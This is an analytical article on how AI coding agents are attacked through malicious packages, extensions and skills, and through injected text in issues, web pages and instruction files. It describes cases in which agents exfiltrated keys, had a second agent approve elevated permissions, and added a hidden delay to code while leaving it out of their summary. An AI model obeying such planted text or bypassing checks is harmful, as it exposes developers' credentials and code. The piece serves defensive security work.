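# Supply-chain attacks on AI coding agents compared with attacks through outside text

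## What a coding agent reads, runs and can reach

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop, with the permissions of the developer or the automated build pipeline that started it. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are well-known examples. Earlier assistants suggested a few lines of code for the developer to accept, while a coding agent installs libraries, runs tests and commits the result itself.

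Attackers reach these agents in two broad ways. A supply-chain attack arrives through something the victim installs or loads on purpose, such as a package or an editor extension. A content-channel attack arrives in text the agent reads while it works, such as a bug report or a web page, written by someone with no write access to the repository. Either can let an attacker act under the developer's account. Which one to defend against first depends partly on how an agent carries out its tasks.

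### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works. The developer types a task. The program around the model, often called the harness, combines the task with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer.

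So the prompt keeps growing, but it must fit within the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one call, input and output combined. Near the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, which could include a developer's opening request to leave the credentials file alone.

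A tool call usually has to pass a permission check before it runs. Claude Code has four modes. In manual mode, it asks before every file edit and shell command. "Accept edits" mode allows file changes and a few common commands without asking, and "plan" mode allows no changes to the source. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it classifies as risky. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code have started in auto mode by default. A developer on default settings therefore sees most commands only after they have run, if at all. Claude Code can undo file edits, but not anything the agent has done to a remote system.

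Many agents also have a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses that a command can access. The sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin points out that in Codex it applies to the built-in shell tool but not to tools the user has added from elsewhere.

### One bug fix and its inputs

Suppose a developer opens a web project in VS Code, starts an agent in the terminal and asks it to fix the login bug in issue 412. As in Anthropic's example, the agent mainly runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant source files, and runs the tests again. The job also brings in a good deal of material from other people.

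Some of that material is already running before the developer types anything. An extension is an add-on that runs as a program inside the editor, and the process that runs extensions has the same permissions as the editor, according to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*. An extension that colours log files can therefore read the keys in the developer's home directory without going through the agent. It can also rewrite files that the agent will load the next time the agent starts.

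When a coding agent starts, it loads instruction files from the repository, typically AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which give standing guidance such as how to run the build and which style to follow. These files are plain text with no permissions of their own, and they influence the agent only because it treats them as the owner's wishes. According to Bolin, Codex gathers standing user instructions from several sources and puts them into the prompt in the same role as the developer's typed request. Claude Code also loads notes it saved in earlier sessions, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, so a bad line saved in one session can re-enter the prompt in later ones.

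The agent then fetches issue 412, probably through a tool server, which is a program that offers an agent extra tools or data. Tool servers usually connect to agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists what a server can supply under the protocol: read-only resources, reusable prompt templates, and tools, which are functions the agent can call. A local server runs with the user's permissions, and one that connects to GitHub also holds a GitHub access token. The server's operator writes the tool descriptions that the model reads when it chooses a tool. Even if the operator is trustworthy, anyone with an account may have written the issue if the repository is public.

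Issue 412 links to an error report in a monitoring service. Error reports often contain the address a visitor requested or the text a visitor typed into a form, so a report that seems internal can include text that an outsider controls. The agent searches the web for the error message and opens a page that seems to explain it. Whoever runs that page controls all of its text, including any that a human reader wouldn't notice.

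Next the agent loads a skill file, a reusable set of written instructions for a kind of task, here authentication code. A skill is usually a folder containing a document called SKILL.md, plus scripts and other assets. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged loading scheme that puts only the needed portion into the context window. In Claude Code, the model sees a short description of each skill at the start and the full text only when the skill is used. The agent therefore picks a skill by its description, which may not match what the scripts do. It then follows the skill using its own access to files, the shell and the network. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing verifies the skill's content as it is loaded.

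Finally the agent concludes that the fix needs a different library for handling login tokens, and installs one.

### How a package arrives, and when its code runs

A registry is a public store of packages. npm is the name of both the main registry for JavaScript and the program that installs from it. If given only a package's name, the program fetches the version tagged "latest" in the registry, or the newest compatible version if "latest" doesn't work with the installed version of Node.js. It matches the name as typed and can't detect when the model has used the wrong name for a library. It then installs the package's dependencies, and their dependencies in turn.

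Projects normally record a range of acceptable versions for each dependency, and a separate lockfile records the exact versions chosen. According to npm's documentation, a plain install reuses the locked versions if they fall inside the ranges; otherwise, npm picks new versions and updates the lockfile. The lockfile protects a project against unexpected new releases of packages it already uses. It does much less when the agent adds a new package, as it is doing here, because there is no locked version to reuse.

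Package code can run at two points, the first of which is during installation. Install scripts are code that a package manager runs automatically at that point, and legitimate packages use them to compile components. Until this summer, npm ran these scripts by default for every dependency, including indirect ones. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July that npm 12 blocks them unless the project has explicitly allowed them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm also used to start a native build for any package that contained a certain build file, even if the package declared no script, and that version 12 stops this too. Version 12 also blocks, by default, dependencies that come from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses. Previously, a Git dependency could substitute its own program for Git and so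 run code even on machines where the user had turned scripts off.

Some gaps remain. Older versions of npm keep the old behaviour. Global installs and one-off runs with the npx command have no project file to record approvals in, so npm handles them through a separate setting. Developers approve scripts with a shell command, which an agent with shell access can also run.

Python's installer, pip, is less strict. Its default configuration "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", according to *Secure installs*, documentation from PyPA, the group that maintains pip. The danger lies mainly in source packages. The 2023 post *Use “pip install” safely* explains that a source package may run a setup script during installation, whereas pip only unpacks a prebuilt package and moves its files into place. Users can tell pip to refuse source packages and to reject any file whose cryptographic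 hash differs from one they have recorded, but both options are off by default.

A malicious package can also run code later, at import, when a program loads it. Its top-level code then runs with the permissions of whoever started the program, and no install-time setting affects this. A human developer might look over a library between installing and using it, but an agent fixing a bug will usually run the tests next, so import can follow install by a few seconds. The change in npm 12 helps with packages that are installed but never used, and with code deep in the dependency tree that no test loads, but it does little about a malicious package that the agent has chosen to use.

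### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

The issue, the error report and the web page are dangerous because of how language models process text, even though they contain no code that anything executes.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a poorly written program passes them to the database as if they were its own. The cure is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data separately so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from a single sequence that contains both the developer's request and the stranger's bug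 report.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker who never talks to the agent plants instructions in material that the model reads as data, and the model follows them. Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw the same underlying fault in both. David C thinks the comparison misleads people by encouraging them to wait for a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. Willison (2025) agrees in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that nobody knows a fully reliable way to prevent these attacks.

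There are partial remedies. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role and ranks the roles by priority, with the system's instructions at the top. Developers can mark outside text as data, and laboratories can train models to give it less authority. David C objects that such measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction, so they make a successful attack less likely without ruling one out.

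The odds of a successful injection may now be quite low. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, relays a test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic on versions of Claude Code from July 2026. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The result is strong, but Anthropic paid for the test, and it measured the model and the classifier together, so it can't show whether the model alone tells instructions from data. Willison wants independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a package whose documentation tells the reader to run a malicious helper tool before the tests. That instruction looks like an ordinary setup note. Because this attack combines text and a package, a defence against only one of them is less reassuring.

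The agent is in the position of what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The stranger who wrote issue 412 can't open the company's private repositories, but the agent reading the issue can. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and says designers should assume that an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools.

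### What there is to steal

Anthropic says Claude Code's tools include "any command you could run", so on a typical developer's machine it can reach several kinds of secrets.

Cloud keys are the most immediately useful to an attacker, who can use them to get into a company's servers and storage and run up its bill. They often sit in a text file inside the project folder. Willison describes a theft of this kind that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025 against Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. A web page posing as an integration guide carried instructions in one-pixel type. The editor's file-reading tools couldn't open the file with the keys because the project's ignore list covered it, so the agent printed the contents with a shell command. The agent then used its browser to send the keys to a site on the default list of permitted domains.

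Repository tokens let their holder read or change code on a service such as GitHub, and developers tend to give them broad access. Maloyan and Namiot observe that a GitHub tool server with such a token doesn't require confirmation for each file, so an agent that starts from a public issue can then read any private repository the token covers.

A publishing credential is the token or identity that lets its holder release a new version of a package or extension. An attacker who steals one can publish under a name that people already trust, so compromising one publisher can spread the attack to that publisher's users. Some npm tokens skip the two-factor check so that automated systems can publish unattended, which means a thief can skip it too. GitHub expects that, from around January 2027, these tokens will only be able to stage a release for a human to approve.

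Willison calls the combination that makes such thefts possible the "lethal trifecta". An agent is exposed when it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. His 2025 example was GitHub's own tool server, which met all three conditions by itself because it could read public issues, read private repositories, and create pull requests that made the private contents public. This kind of theft fails if any one condition is missing. The login fix meets all three without unusual configuration, with keys in the project folder, a stranger's issue in the prompt, and a shell with network access.

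The test has limits for someone choosing defences. It concerns data leaving, but an agent can delete a database or add a backdoor to the code without sending anything out. The test also doesn't fit malicious extensions or packages very well, because they are programs with their own access to files and the network, and they work just as well if the model is never fooled.

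## Sorting the attack routes

During the login fix, outside material reached the agent through an extension, an instruction file, a tool server, an issue, an error report, a web page, a skill and a package. One control may cover several of these routes and miss the rest, so it is more useful to a defender to sort them than to list them. This section sorts them by what access the attacker needs, whether the attack is code or text, when it acts, and how long it lasts.

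### What access the attacker needs

Some routes, such as web pages and issues on public repositories, need no access. The attacker only has to get an agent to read the text and act on it.

A publisher account lets its holder upload packages, extensions or skills, and it may be almost as easy to get. Qu and colleagues point out that SkillsMP, a public marketplace with more than 631,000 skills, requires no security review. But somebody still has to install the upload, so attackers pick names that resemble those of popular packages, or register invented package names, which models suggest even though no such packages exist.

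An attacker with a stolen publishing credential can reach people who already use the package. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) groups lookalike names, compromised maintainer accounts and malicious updates as ways to get hostile code into an agent's environment, but a defender has to treat them differently. A rule that the agent may add only well-known packages would stop most lookalikes, but not a hijacked release of a package the project has used for years. Skills have the same weakness. An attacker can poison a skill before publication or change it silently in a later update, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026).

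An attacker with write access to the repository can change both the code and the files that an agent treats as its owner's instructions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) ranks four kinds of attacker, each with more access and harder to detect than the last. Insiders are the hardest to detect because their access is legitimate.

### Code or text

Code runs without needing a model's approval, while text works only if a model reads it and acts on it. Settings files look like text, but they belong with code because the program applies them without any decision by the model. *Beyond source code*, a Google post (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), sorts the files around a coding agent by whether they execute, instruct, connect or extend. One of its examples of a file that connects is a settings file that sends Claude Code's traffic to an unknown third party's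 server instead of Anthropic's.

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the attack would still work if the model ignored every planted instruction. A planted instruction is anything the attacker wrote for the model to follow, including a tool description or a line in AGENTS.md.

A malicious package would still work against a model trained to resist injection, so the defender has to control what the agent installs and what the installed program can reach. For example, the defender can delay adopting new releases, block install scripts and keep credentials out of the agent's environment.

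A hostile bug report would not work if the model refused to follow it or a filter removed the text first. The defender therefore has extra chances to stop the attack, but neither is reliable. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) explains that documentation in a repository legitimately contains instructions, such as installation commands, so a filter has to guess which ones are hostile. If it misses one, the harm depends on the agent's permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this argument about enforced limits on what an agent can do. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) goes further and treats security as a property of the architecture and its permissions rather than of any single agent's behaviour.

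Limits on permissions therefore help whatever the test result, but they don't prevent every attack. For example, a limit that stops an agent from sending keys to a stranger won't keep it from committing a weak login check.

### Text that contains no instruction

The test needs some care when the attacker's text doesn't tell the model to do anything. Jha et al. distinguish injection, which corrupts the instructions an agent follows, from poisoning, which corrupts the premises it reasons from. An insecure example in a login library's documentation contains no instructions, but an agent that relies on it may build the flaw into the whole codebase.

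Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, forged trusted data instead of planting instructions. A GitHub comment reaches the agent as a record with several fields. GitHub fills in the author's name, so the agent can normally rely on it, while the commenter controls the body. The researchers wrote comment bodies that models misread as containing additional fields, which made a stranger's comment appear to come from a maintainer. The agent then carried on with its owner's task using false information. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 0.0 to 0.7 percent of attempts, while forged data succeeded in up to 50 percent. Those defences try to keep data from passing as instructions but don't separate trusted data from untrusted data.

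Poisoned documentation and forged comments work even on a model that ignores every planted instruction, so a literal reading of the test would group them with malware. A broader test is whether the attack would still work if the attacker's text had no effect on the model. Both attacks would then fail, so they belong with hostile issues and web pages. Even so, a low success rate for planted instructions does not guarantee that a model will resist either attack.

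### When it acts and how long it lasts

An attack can take effect during installation, at the start of a session or in the middle of a task. The earlier it takes effect, the fewer checks can run before it.

*CARI* (2026) distinguishes attacks by when they act. Some place hostile content in a repository, issue or pull request before the agent runs. More recent ones act closer to execution, for example through a tool's replies. A scanner can examine planted content before the agent starts, but a tool's reply doesn't exist until the agent calls the tool, so any check has to happen during the task.

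Text in an issue normally affects one task, but if the agent can write files, the effect may be permanent. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot in which text in an issue or code comment led the agent to edit the editor's settings, after which the agent ran tools without asking for approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. Closing the issue would not have undone the change to the settings. Similarly, removing a malicious package leaves behind anything it wrote elsewhere.

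### The routes in one table

The table applies the four questions and the test to each route. "None" means that a free account or a web page is enough.

| Route | Access needed | Code or text | When it acts | How long it lasts | Works if the model ignores planted instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package with a lookalike or invented name | Publisher account | Code | Install or import | Until removal, plus anything it leaves behind | Yes |
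| Hijacked release of a known package | Stolen publishing credential | Code | Install or import | Until removal, plus anything it leaves behind | Yes |
| Malicious extension | Publisher account | Code | Editor start | Every session until removal | Yes |
| Hijacked update to an extension or assistant | Stolen publishing credential | Code | First start after the update | Until a clean version replaces it | Yes |
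| Local tool server's program | Publisher account or stolen credential | Code | Session start | Every session until removal | Yes |
| Tool server's descriptions and replies | Publisher account or stolen credential | Text | Session start or mid-task | While the server stays connected | No |
| Skill's instructions | Publisher account or stolen credential | Text | Mid-task, when the agent loads the skill | Until removal | No |
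| Skill's scripts | Publisher account or stolen credential | Code | Mid-task, when the agent runs them | Until removal, plus anything they leave behind | Depends on why the agent runs them |
| Instruction file | Write access; none if the agent loads it from an unmerged pull request | Text | Session start | Until someone reverts it | No |
| Settings or tasks file | Write access | Code, in effect | When the project opens or the session starts | Until someone reverts it | Yes |
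| README, code comment or other documentation | Control of the project, or an accepted pull request | Text | Mid-task | While the text stays up | No |
| Issue, pull request description or comment | None | Text | Mid-task | One task, unless the agent saves something | No |
| Web page or error report | None | Text | Mid-task | One task, unless the agent saves something | No |

Attacks through packages and extensions are supply-chain attacks that don't depend on the model's behavior. Attacks through issues, web pages and error reports are content-channel attacks, and all of them depend on how the model responds. Skills, tool descriptions and merged instruction files are harder to classify. Attacks through them are supply-chain attacks, because the victim loads the malicious text on purpose, but they work only if the model follows the instructions in that text.

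A defender can inspect these files before use, as with a package, and the model may still refuse to follow their instructions, as with an issue. But tools made for packages may not be enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that hash verification can't detect what a malicious skill does through its meaning. A matching hash shows only that nobody has altered the file since the hash was recorded, so it doesn't reveal instructions that were hostile from the start.

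### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

The access column doesn't show whose agent is attacked. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examines who writes each kind of text on GitHub and whose agent reads it. A project's maintainers write its README, and visitors' agents read it, such as when a developer asks one to integrate the library. An attack there usually requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users. Anyone can write an issue or pull request, and the maintainers' agents read it, often while holding a token for the repository.

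Nakibly and Babo expected attacks to concentrate in issues and pull requests. Of the 47 attacks they found, 43 were there, though they searched far more issues and pull requests than READMEs.

They define an attack by its victim, because the same words can be harmless or hostile. A project that tells its own triage agent to skip an issue is configuring it, while an outsider who tells that agent to skip a security check is attacking it. A scanner that looks only at the wording can't distinguish between these cases.

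The distinction also helps a team see where it is exposed. A company with private repositories is exposed mainly through the documentation and packages it takes from others, plus any customer text in its issue tracker or error reports. The maintainers of a popular public project face all of these risks, along with issues filed by strangers.

### Attacks that combine code and text

Many attacks use text to get code onto a machine, or use code to plant text. The test still works for these if a defender applies it separately to each step and each victim.

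Some skills list a fake prerequisite, telling the agent to install a required program that is actually malware. The attack needs the model to follow that instruction, but it no longer depends on the model once the program is running. A scan of the skill folder may find only an ordinary-looking install command, so a rule about what the agent may install is probably the more dependable control. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) looks at skills that steer the agent towards an attacker's package, and notes that human reviewers can often spot an explicit recommendation, particularly if the package's name has nothing to do with the skill's purpose.

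*One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a useful helper, such as a spreadsheet formula checker, to an existing skill. The helper imports a second file that does the harm. In tests on four combinations of agent and model, with two attempts per task, the harmful action occurred in 69 to 88 percent of cases on one benchmark and 71 to 96 percent on the other. These figures assume that the victim already has the altered skill, and the harmful actions targeted test files and mock services. Removing the skill's usage guide lowered the rates, so the text contributes to the attack. But it reads like normal documentation and contains no hostile instruction for the model to refuse. A defender should therefore treat such a skill as code and inspect every file it can run.

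Planting an instruction file normally requires write access. An automated reviewer, however, may check out a stranger's pull request and load its AGENTS.md file before anyone has approved the change. The stranger then needs no write access, and their text reaches the model as if the owner had written it. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found in *GitInject* that several models obeyed such a file after refusing the same instruction in the pull request's description. The attack fails the test because it depends on the model, but the simplest fix is to change the harness so that it loads instruction files only from a branch the owners have approved.

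A README written to persuade models can belong in either group. If it persuades an agent to choose a malicious package, the package would harm anyone who installed it, and the README only increases the number of victims. The defence is the same as for any malicious package, including one that looks clean but imports its malicious code from elsewhere. ReversingLabs found packages of this kind on npm, used as bait for developers and coding agents.

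The Hacker News (2026) reports a demonstration of the opposite case. Researchers added files to geopy, a Python library for map coordinates, and a README note that suggested running a security script before opening a pull request. The script started a hidden program, but the library's own code did not, so installing and using the library would not have started it. The attack depended on an agent or a person following the note.

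A hostile README may also come from an outsider. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes an attacker who edits only a project's setup documentation, so that agents install a package from the wrong server, under the wrong name or at a vulnerable version. The attacker needs someone to accept the edit, but according to the paper, projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically.

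A malicious issue can lead to a poisoned release. PromptArmor demonstrated how such an attack could begin. An outsider's issue contained a hidden command to install a package. Codex asked for extra permissions to run the command, a second AI agent approved the request, and the package's install script ran outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. If that user can publish a package, the attacker may be able to do so too. Isbarov and colleagues cite an attack on the coding agent Cline that led to an unauthorised npm release in February 2026.

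A chain like this starts as a content-channel attack on the maintainer, and it would have failed if the maintainer's model had ignored the issue. It then becomes a supply-chain attack on everyone who installs the release, and their own model's resistance to injection does not protect them. The maintainer needs to restrict the agent that reads issues, while the users need controls on new releases.

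Malicious code can also plant text for an agent to read. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious Go library wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected that it was running inside Codex. The agent followed the file's instructions, added a five-minute delay to the program and left the delay out of its summary of the change.

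OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and NVIDIA called this a fair assessment. The test supports this conclusion, because a library that can write files can do plenty of harm without the agent. But the planted file makes cleanup harder, because on a developer's own machine it could keep influencing the agent after someone removes the library.

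### How this compares with other classifications

In a January 2026 survey, Maloyan and Namiot classify prompt injection along three dimensions. The delivery vector is how the instruction arrives, whether directly in the user's input, indirectly in outside content, or through a protocol such as MCP. The modality is its form, which may be plain text, code whose meaning misleads the model, or an image or sound. Propagation is whether the attack happens once, persists, or spreads by itself to other repositories, packages or agents.

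Propagation largely matches the question of how long an attack lasts, and it usefully adds spreading, which the table above leaves out. Modality matters for anyone choosing a filter, since a text-only filter will miss an instruction in a screenshot. Delivery vector is less helpful for setting priorities because it puts rules files (instruction files for particular editors), code comments, issues and pull requests in one group. Anyone can write an issue, but changing a rules file normally requires write access. Maloyan and Namiot say that the categories overlap and are meant to describe an attack's components.

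They also define three levels of attacker. A content injector can write issues, pull requests, documentation and web pages. A tool publisher can also publish tool servers, skills and extensions. A network attacker can also intercept or redirect traffic, a route the table above doesn't cover. No level specifically covers an attacker with a stolen publishing credential or write access to the repository.

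The survey also assumes that the attacker can reach the user's machine only through what the agent exposes. This assumption fits malicious extensions poorly, because they run on that machine as programs. It makes more sense for a survey of prompt injection, since an ordinary malicious package that contains no instructions for the model doesn't obviously belong in one.

Jha et al. put supply-chain attackers in a separate class, alongside external attackers, compromised insiders, third parties who control a tool or service, and compromised agents. The last category is awkward for choosing defences, because an agent that has followed instructions in a stranger's bug report was compromised by an external attacker, and the defender still has to find out how the text reached the agent.

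Maloyan and Namiot report 42 attack techniques and 18 defence mechanisms in their survey's abstract, but 31 and 12 in its list of contributions. Anyone claiming that a product covers a given share of the survey's techniques would have to specify which total they used.

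## Deciding which packages an agent may install

At the end of the login fix, the agent installed a new library for handling login tokens. Even if the agent picks the right library, an attacker may have taken it over and published a malicious release. The agent may also pick a package that was malicious from the start, for example because the model made up a name that an attacker had already registered. Hijacked releases come first here because they can succeed without any mistake by the agent and also reach projects that adopted the package years ago.

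### How a good package turns bad

In an account takeover, an attacker gains control of a legitimate project and publishes a new version containing malware. Endor Labs' *npm account takeovers are a growing malware trend* reports that takeovers account for a tiny share of malicious npm packages but do disproportionate damage because people already trust the projects.

Some attackers start by deceiving a package's maintainer. Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js maintainer's blog, describes an attempt that looked like ordinary professional outreach, except that the contact kept pressing the maintainer to install "review software" from a direct download link. The same campaign targeted the maintainers of Lodash, dotenv and other very popular packages.

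A worm spreads from one compromised package to others by running on a developer's machine or a build server, looking for publishing credentials, and using them to publish infected versions of every other package they cover. Those versions then do the same on the machines that install them. After the first npm worm of this kind, in 2025, GitHub, which owns the registry, removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

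A later worm started on August 4, 2026 with keyv, a caching library that has roughly 127 million weekly downloads. The attacker took over the maintainer's GitHub account and published a release whose install script stole credentials. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* attributes the speed of the spread to build servers, which install long chains of dependencies and often hold publishing tokens. The worm could therefore spread between projects without human action. Elastic's *Shai-Hulud strikes again* describes the same mechanism, in which stolen npm credentials let the worm add a backdoor to every other package the maintainer could publish.

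Estimates of the size of the Keyv-linked npm worm vary widely. The security firm SafeDep verified 353 infected versions across 79 package names and put the wider total at 442 versions across 353 names. Another firm, Aikido, later reported at least 868 packages and 1,381 versions. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) notes that there was no complete public list to check the larger totals against. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) puts the affected packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month. That figure reflects the packages' popularity, and probably far fewer machines were infected.

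OSV (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, records that the worm also planted startup hooks in the settings folders of Claude Code and VS Code, so opening an infected repository could be enough to run the worm.

### AsyncAPI and code that runs on import

On July 14, three weeks before the keyv attack, an attacker published five malicious versions of four packages belonging to AsyncAPI, a project that maintains a standard for describing event-driven interfaces. Raj and Misal (2026), writing for Endor Labs, put the four packages' weekly downloads at about 2.96 million across all versions.

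In its post-mortem, AsyncAPI traces the attack to a pull request. The project's automated workflow for previewing proposed documentation ran outsiders' code with access to the project's secrets. The attacker's pull request extracted the credential of an automation account with administrative access across the organisation. Dozens of spam pull requests opened around the same time kept the maintainers busy. Someone had already proposed a fix for the workflow, but nobody had merged it.

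Other accounts are less certain about the pull request. Microsoft (2026) found that the vulnerable workflow ran before the attacker's first push, but says public records don't establish how the attacker got the credential. Semgrep's *Miasma v3 Hit 4 AsyncAPI Packages* (2026), written on the day of the attack, says the attacker didn't use a malicious pull request. AsyncAPI could inspect its own systems, so its version is probably the best available.

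The attacker then pushed malicious code to branches from which AsyncAPI publishes automatically. The project's own release process put the first three packages on npm at about 07:10 UTC, and npm had removed all five versions by 11:18.

Unlike the keyv releases, these packages had no install script, so blocking install scripts did not stop the attack. The malicious code was in ordinary source files and ran as soon as a program imported them. It started a hidden process, downloaded a second program and gave the attacker a remote shell, which let them run any command on the machine.

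Korolevski (2026), in *Miasma Worm Returns to npm*, suggests that the attacker may have chosen this method because npm 12 blocks install scripts by default. Semgrep sees the choice as a sign that the change is working, since code that waits for import runs on fewer machines than code that runs on every install. This view has some merit, but the keyv worm used an install script three weeks later and still infected hundreds of packages, so evidently enough machines were still running install scripts for the old method to work. The benefit Semgrep describes is also smaller when an agent runs the tests right after installing a package.

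The difference matters more after an incident. Korolevski warns that finding one of the bad versions in a lockfile doesn't prove that the malware ran. A team using agents can check the session logs for commands that would have loaded the package, such as a test run or a build. If the team can't rule out that the package was loaded, it should treat the machine as compromised and replace the machine's credentials from a clean machine.

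@IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) describes a function in the AsyncAPI malware that alters the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other tools so that opening a repository runs the malware again. Some coverage gave the impression that the malware did rewrite these settings, but both Microsoft and Korolevski found that the attacker had switched the function off, along with automatic credential theft and spreading. The attacker could still have done all three by hand through the remote shell. The keyv worm did rewrite agent settings.

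The sources also disagree about the malware's family. Korolevski calls it a new variant of the Miasma worm, which infected Red Hat's npm packages in June. AsyncAPI says the malware uses the Miasma name but has little direct connection with the earlier worm.

### What a provenance record proves

All five AsyncAPI releases carried valid provenance, a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced a package. The records were accurate because the code had come from AsyncAPI's repository through its release process, but nobody at AsyncAPI had approved the code.

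Provenance, a record from the project's build service, helps protect against stolen publishing tokens. If a thief uses a stolen token to upload a release from a laptop, the release will lack this record, and a user who requires one will reject it. Provenance doesn't stop a thief who can push code to the repository, because that thief can have the build service produce a genuine record.

Attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid provenance in 2026. On June 1, an attacker published more than 30 Red Hat packages after compromising a maintainer's account and adding a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages passed every trust check and that the attacker did not need to change the protected main branch. Cycode's *No install required* reports that the keyv releases also had valid provenance.

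In September, someone used a maintainer's account to publish a malicious version of dforge-mcp, a tool server distributed through npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* quotes the security firm CloudSEK: "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

A stricter check would compare each release's provenance record with those of earlier releases. The temporary branches in the Red Hat case would probably have stood out. In the AsyncAPI case, the attacker used the normal workflow and release branches, so the comparison would have shown nothing unusual. Requiring provenance is still worthwhile for packages that have always had it, because a release without it is suspicious. But a valid record doesn't justify letting a new release skip other checks.

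### Taking over a publishing identity without stealing it

Most of these releases went through trusted publishing, an npm feature meant to make stolen tokens less of a problem. npm explains that maintainers who use it don't need to keep a long-lived token. Instead, they name a GitHub repository and a workflow file that are allowed to publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

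Until October 2026, an attacker could sometimes satisfy this check without stealing anything. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes the flaw, which researchers at Bloom Security found. npm identified the authorised repository by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become free. Anyone who then created a repository with that name and a workflow file with the right filename could publish the package.

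Bloom tested the full attack on its own package and found more than 1,500 other packages exposed. Bloom says it counted only names that an attacker could claim, since GitHub retires some old names when an owner account is renamed or deleted. The exposed packages had over a million downloads a month in total, or several hundred each on average. That is far fewer than keyv has, but a package with few downloads may be a dependency of a more widely used one.

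A release published this way would have had valid provenance. A user comparing its repository name with those of older releases would probably have missed the change, because the attacker's repository had the same name as the original and only the permanent numbers would have differed.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. A new trusted-publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours if nobody has validated it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub hasn't said whether it also tied older configurations to their repositories' permanent identities. It isn't known whether anyone exploited the flaw. Maintainers can list their configurations and check that each one still points to a repository they own, but the people who install their packages had no comparable check.

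### Names that models invent

Bloom also estimates, from data on dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, breaks the developer figure down to two to three direct installs a day on machines that run five or more agents. This is consistent with 350 a month only if the daily rate is per agent. Bloom is a vendor and these are its own measurements, but even a much lower figure would be more than most developers review.

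Some of the packages that models suggest don't exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found 205,474 distinct invented package names in 576,000 generated code samples. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models mentioned were invented, compared with 21.7 percent for open-source models. Slopsquatting means registering such names in the hope that a developer or an agent will install them.

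*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The fourth version, from November, covers 199,840 responses and checks each suspect name against the live registries. Its figures replace the higher ones in earlier versions, some of which counted correct import statements as invented packages.

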